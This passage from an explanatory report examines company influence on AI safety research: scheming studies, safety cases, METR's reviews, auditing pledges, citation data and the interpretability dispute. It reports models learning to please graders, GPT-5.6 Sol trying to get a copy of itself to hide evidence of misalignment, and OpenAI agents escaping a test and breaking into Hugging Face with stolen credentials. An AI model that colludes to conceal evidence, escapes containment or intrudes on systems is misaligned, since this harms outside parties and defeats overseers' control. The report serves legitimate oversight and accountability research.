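Only OpenAI had the intermediate versions of o3, so Apollo needed its cooperation to do this experiment. OpenAI could have done the work itself, but having an outside partner makes the result easier to believe.

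A larger group from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research followed in December with *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues), which offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

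Both papers suggest that a standard way of improving AI products can also teach models to please a grader. That finding is inconvenient for the companies involved, so neither paper looks like the "safe" research that Legg and colleagues described. The papers are good evidence that companies will support research on some uncomfortable questions. However, joint authorship does not show who proposed the question, and a study that a company declined to support would leave no paper.

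### The comparison with ape language research

The scheming research that Apollo is known for has critics within the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compared it with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Summerfield is an Oxford neuroscientist who also works at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the criticism did not come from people who dismiss AI risk.

Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes sign language. They identified three mistakes in both: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory of what the experiments were testing. In the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some observers took this as a new word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed video of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many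 of Nim's signs imitated what the teachers had just signed.

In a passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they also worried that most of the claims came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. These researchers may sincerely want to prevent harm and still read too much into a model's behaviour.

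The criticism fits some of Apollo's early tests fairly well. The researchers often told a model to pursue its goal at all costs, so it is not very surprising if the model did. But Meinke and colleagues claimed only that models could scheme, not that they usually did. When they repeated some tests without the strong instruction, a few models still schemed.

Later researchers answered more of the objection. Højmark and colleagues changed one belief at a time and compared versions of the same model, which is much better evidence than a striking transcript. Van der Weij and colleagues supplied some of the missing theory. Terrace studied a single chimpanzee, Nim, but AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions if its developer lets them.

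Evidence from outside the laboratory has also grown. OpenAI told METR about incidents, not staged by researchers, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The model may have been trying to finish a task and had no lasting aims of its own, so Summerfield and colleagues' warning about attributing human motives to models remains useful even where the behaviour is real. Their point about the small community is less dated, since many of the newer papers come from the same few organizations.

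### Safety cases

Evaluators, companies and governments need a way to argue about such evidence without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. One candidate is the safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear engineers already make arguments of this kind. US regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that serious damage to its core would happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the regulators specify how to calculate that frequency.

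Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched what a developer could argue about a model that might scheme:

1. The model is not capable of scheming.
2. The model could scheme but could not cause serious harm by doing so.
3. The developer's controls would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

Evidence that the model is aligned could support any of these arguments. Contributors to the sketch included people from Apollo, METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A company could use such a document to decide whether to release a model, an evaluator could challenge its assumptions, and a regulator could require one. Academics could work on the assumptions that nobody yet knows how to test.

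In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

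Anthropic shared non-public material for the review, METR published its objections in May, and by November METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report. This is some of the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. The disagreement was also more useful because the argument was laid out in steps, so METR could say which one failed.

The nuclear comparison is limited because reactor designers can calculate a failure rate from known physics, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does. Balesni and colleagues admitted that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind the paper's arguments. A company that writes its own safety case also chooses which dangers to discuss. METR did notice omissions in Anthropic's report, but a reviewer who sees only what the company provides will not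 notice all of them. In November 2025, METR (2025) said it aimed to begin work on safety cases for alignment in 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Good access depends on employees who will explain what the documents leave out. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible. OpenAI asked METR to assess what the models had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their analysis in late August.

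On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

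Korbak said he was told that OpenAI had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

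The public evidence is not enough to settle this. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose too much, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. But the effect on METR does not depend entirely on who is right. An employee who has read that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and does not know what he was allowed to disclose, has good reason to say less in the next interview.

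OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR. The report on attacks against its monitoring systems came out on 22 October, less than two weeks later, though much of the work may have been done before the dismissals.

### Auditors and legal duties

Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, used the Hugging Face incident to argue for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams.

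The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 several companies signed an accord with the White House, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to adopting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

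*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The Illinois law was signed in July, and the audit requirement begins in 2028.

A legal duty means a company can no longer refuse every outsider, but it may leave auditors dependent on the company in other ways. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing the contract, the same problem that Apollo's fees create. If the auditor can see only the released model, the audit will miss the incidents from which METR learned most about GPT-5.6 Sol. And if the company can still stop the auditor from publishing, readers will be no better off than they were under METR's agreement. A law would change more if it required someone other than the company to appoint the auditor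 and guaranteed the auditor access to internal records and the right to publish conclusions. The Health Effects Institute separated its sponsors from its reviewers in a similar way, but with a regulator's power behind the arrangement.

Giving a government agency the power to appoint auditors or demand access would make evaluators less dependent on companies and more dependent on the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the accord with the companies and has an interest in showing that the accord works.

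## What publication records show about company influence

Each fund, fellowship or evaluator influences a limited number of projects. Researchers have counted papers, citations and funding acknowledgements across thousands of publications to find out whether companies have influenced AI research as a whole. These counts are good evidence of which topics are heavily studied and whose work other researchers use, but much weaker evidence of why researchers choose those topics or use that work.

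### Who cites company-funded papers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgements to identify funders. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The table covers 2018 to 2022.

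| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit money. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding, but this comparison is misleading because the threshold for high impact differed between the groups. Each group's threshold was its h-index, the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each. This was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones.

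The link between funding and citations is also weaker than Gnewuch and Ruas state. They found a correlation of 0.133 and concluded that funding type accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

The other two effects they found are small. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 per cent more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months. Companies put much of their money into language and vision research, and the fast pace of those fields may explain the difference.

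Citations can also reflect usefulness. Meta's paper on PyTorch, a free software library for machine learning, is heavily cited because researchers use the library. Companies may also choose to fund people whose work is already popular.

Acknowledgements are an incomplete record of funding. In the neighbouring field of social media research, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. Their paper, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, reported that readers could find a tie in 20 per cent of the papers themselves, while a search of public data found one for 49 per cent. The search probably missed many more, because the public data included only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on the CVs of the journals' academic editors.

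The 49 per cent figure uses a broad definition of a tie. An author who had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee counted as having one, even if the new paper never mentioned Microsoft. The figure is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of influence.

### What companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. A company received credit for half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

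The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which happens before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The companies published fewer papers on generative AI than the universities, but their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The true gap is probably wider, because the data left out the roughly 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper.

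Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people are using a product. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers mentioned any such risk. The next table shows their counts for five of the eight subjects as a share of each group's total output.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
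| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

This pattern only partly fits companies' interests. Companies devoted twice as much attention as universities to false statements and coding errors, which annoy customers and can lead to lawsuits. They devoted much less than universities to misinformation, whose victims are often not customers. But they gave persuasion and flattery at least as much attention as universities did. Universities may also publish more on medicine because many have medical schools.

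The sorting also exaggerates the divide between research before and after release, because each paper could go in only one category. Several papers on models that flatter their users, for example, went under alignment. Another limitation is that the data end in March 2025. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says that the large companies concentrated on models' abilities "until very recently", and cites newer company research on how people use AI.

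Strauss and colleagues say universities and companies publish little about products in use because of commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts the risk of extinction first, but they tested neither explanation. They say the philosophy reached universities through centers such as Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. They also note that only companies have detailed records of how people use their products, which could explain why universities publish so little on the subject, but not why companies do.

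### From counts to causes

Suppose a professor who has always studied false statements by chatbots wins a grant from Google and publishes another paper on them. A second professor drops a project on misinformation to win the same kind of grant, and also publishes a paper on false statements. Publication records list both as company-funded, but the company changed only the second professor's research. The records also omit a third professor, who kept studying misinformation, ran out of money and published nothing.

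In the social media study, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern would suit a company that prefers to blame its users, but the team acknowledged that they, too, could not show that funding had changed what anyone studied.

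*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier article by some of the same researchers, describes how such redirection could work. It argues that a company can distort a field without falsifying anything, by withholding unwelcome findings, publishing welcome ones, funding academics whose research interests already suit it, and deciding who gets its data. As those academics are promoted and become editors and reviewers, their preferences spread to people the company never funded.

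A company can also apply different standards to benefits and harms. Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved well-being. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large if there were no real effect. A collaboration between Meta and academics later tested whether leaving the platform changed how people voted in 2020. It found a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Because the team had tested many outcomes, it corrected for the higher chance of a false positive. The corrected p-value was 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the team reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but the result would still have counted under the limit Meta's researchers had used for well-being, though two studies are too few to show that Meta does this as a policy.

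The article proposes several rules for journals:

- Require independent ethics approval for companies' experiments on people, as journals already do for universities.
- Prompt authors, reviewers and editors repeatedly to disclose company ties, and audit past papers for ties that nobody declared.
- Retract papers whose authors hid a tie, and remove reviewers who did the same.
- Ask whether the company could have seen the results before it committed to publishing them.
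- Stop marking down independent researchers for failing to share data that a company forbids them to share.

Requiring both ethics approval and a public register of studies would also give outsiders an idea of how much company research is never published. But these rules would cover only part of AI safety research, because companies publish much of their work on their own websites and many other researchers post papers online without waiting for a journal.

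### Review before publication

The most direct evidence that companies influence what their own researchers publish comes from former employees. One told Transformer that OpenAI had an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances rather than the quality of the research. He said this affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

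These accounts are anonymous and may come from the same person. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected that such insulation had become harder to maintain. The companies have also published some findings that reflect badly on their own training methods, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research. The review therefore doesn't stop all unwelcome research, but only the company knows how much it stops. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues note reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Such a policy could distort the publication record even if nobody at the company meant to hide a danger.

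### How researchers judge each sector

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly studied why the field does so few studies with human participants, but the interviews also covered whose evidence people trust.

A manager at a nonprofit objected to the common belief that AI companies know best because they have the best scientists. The manager argued that the companies also have a commercial reason to make their models look robust. The nonprofit funds student fellowships at universities, which have ethics boards and which it considers more neutral. Other interviewees valued the companies' talent and their data on how people use AI. One doctoral student suspected that AI safety researchers were also prejudiced against traditional academia, because they think much of the good work has come from outside it.

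Bo and colleagues suggest nonprofits could act as neutral intermediaries between companies and universities, but some researchers may not see them as neutral. One academic said a conference meant to unite safety and ethics still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

Academic supervisors also influence research. One student's adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and more general AI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" other questions while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Cost also affects which studies get done. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000.

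Most survey respondents worked at universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but they can't show how common each opinion is.

### Three explanations for crowded topics

A research topic may be crowded because companies want answers to it, or because a few philanthropic funders do. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients working on the arrival of very powerful AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down may have few other places to apply. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the site's criticism of the field's narrow funding more credible.

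The third explanation is that some questions can only be studied with frontier models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the results of models that companies keep closed. If so, research that requires such models will concentrate in companies regardless of researchers' preferences. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that although many researchers believe they must join a company to work on the best models, some employees have little more access than academics do.

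### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which MATS had judged over-represented, is a good test of these explanations because critics have blamed its popularity on particular backers. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that the attention it receives should depend on its record and not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

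Their scientific argument is that a large model resembles the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing every molecule. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out the rare cases in which models are most likely to fail dangerously. They also cite disappointing results from two lines of research. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of one large model that handled a single task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique.

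The article gives no evidence about grants to support the remark about Anthropic and grantmakers. It also offers a different explanation, that mathematically inclined researchers are drawn to the ideal of a complete, mechanical account. Hendrycks has a stake in the dispute as well. The article recommends a rival approach he has worked on, which looks at patterns across many of a model's artificial neurons. According to his author page at AI Frontiers, he edits the magazine, which published the article, and directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine.

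Defenders of interpretability research think the problem is too important to abandon. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls understanding how models operate a task of "overriding importance", and hopes for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. Potts (2025) reports rapid technical progress and a fast-growing number of successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts works at Stanford, but wrote the piece for a meeting that Anthropic had helped to organize. Support extends beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

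Company interest explains some of the history of interpretability research. Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how AI models work internally, and says his own view of the work comes from his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies therefore supported this research before Anthropic existed, but they no longer agree about it. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. Google and Anthropic sell similar products, so commercial interest alone can't explain why Google's team pulled back while Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was asking for more interpretability research.

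The DeepMind team had scientific reasons for the change. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to plan this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. This is a fair defence of some long-term research, but it would justify almost any project and doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend on a particular one.

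Philanthropic money probably helped interpretability spread. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were joining in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But Coefficient Giving evidently did not insist on the topic, since MATS, which it supports, roughly halved interpretability's share of its fellows within a year and went on to receive more money.

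The need for frontier models explains the least here, since much of this research uses fairly small models. Outsiders may even choose interpretability because they can do it without a company's permission. Most plausibly, company researchers made the topic prominent, grants and eager students spread it, and openly available models let almost anyone take part. Hendrycks and Hiscott may be right that interpretability receives too much attention, but they have not shown that Anthropic and its allies are the main reason.

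### A close community

The explanations are hard to separate partly because many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the companies and the funders. An idea can pass from a company to a grant-maker in conversation without leaving a record.

This closeness has benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to recruit someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People who trust one another can also share early results and warn of problems quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences need about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in slower-moving fields. Peer review would not always add much, since some overworked reviewers in computer science now have ChatGPT do their reviews.

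Fewer outsiders check AI safety research for mistakes when researchers don't publish it in the usual venues. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing there, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods, which wastes time in a field that values speed.

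Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one part of this separation by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. The divide may be less sharp than this suggests, because they sorted papers by keyword and 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both camps. They also excluded preprints, and so missed much of what the safety community writes. Their map does not show whether money contributed to the divide, since the two camps could have drifted apart without any company or donor wanting them to.

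### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different order of events, which researchers could check with records that mostly exist but are not public.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company interest | Academics change topics after their first company grant, and companies hold back more papers on some subjects than on others | Researchers' full funding histories, and companies' logs of papers they delayed or refused |
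| Philanthropic funders | A topic grows after grants for it increase, and applicants who are turned down leave it | Dated grants and rejected applications, sorted by topic |
| Need for frontier models | Outsiders take up a topic soon after they gain access to suitable models, even without new grants | The dates and terms of model access, and what researchers did with it |

Google DeepMind's change of direction makes it possible to partly test for influence without any company's cooperation. The team publicly asked researchers in industry and academia to follow it. If academics with no ties to Google or the large donors have moved away from reverse-engineering as quickly as those with ties, the disappointing results are probably the reason. If mainly those with ties have moved, influence is a more likely explanation, although they may also have heard about the results first.
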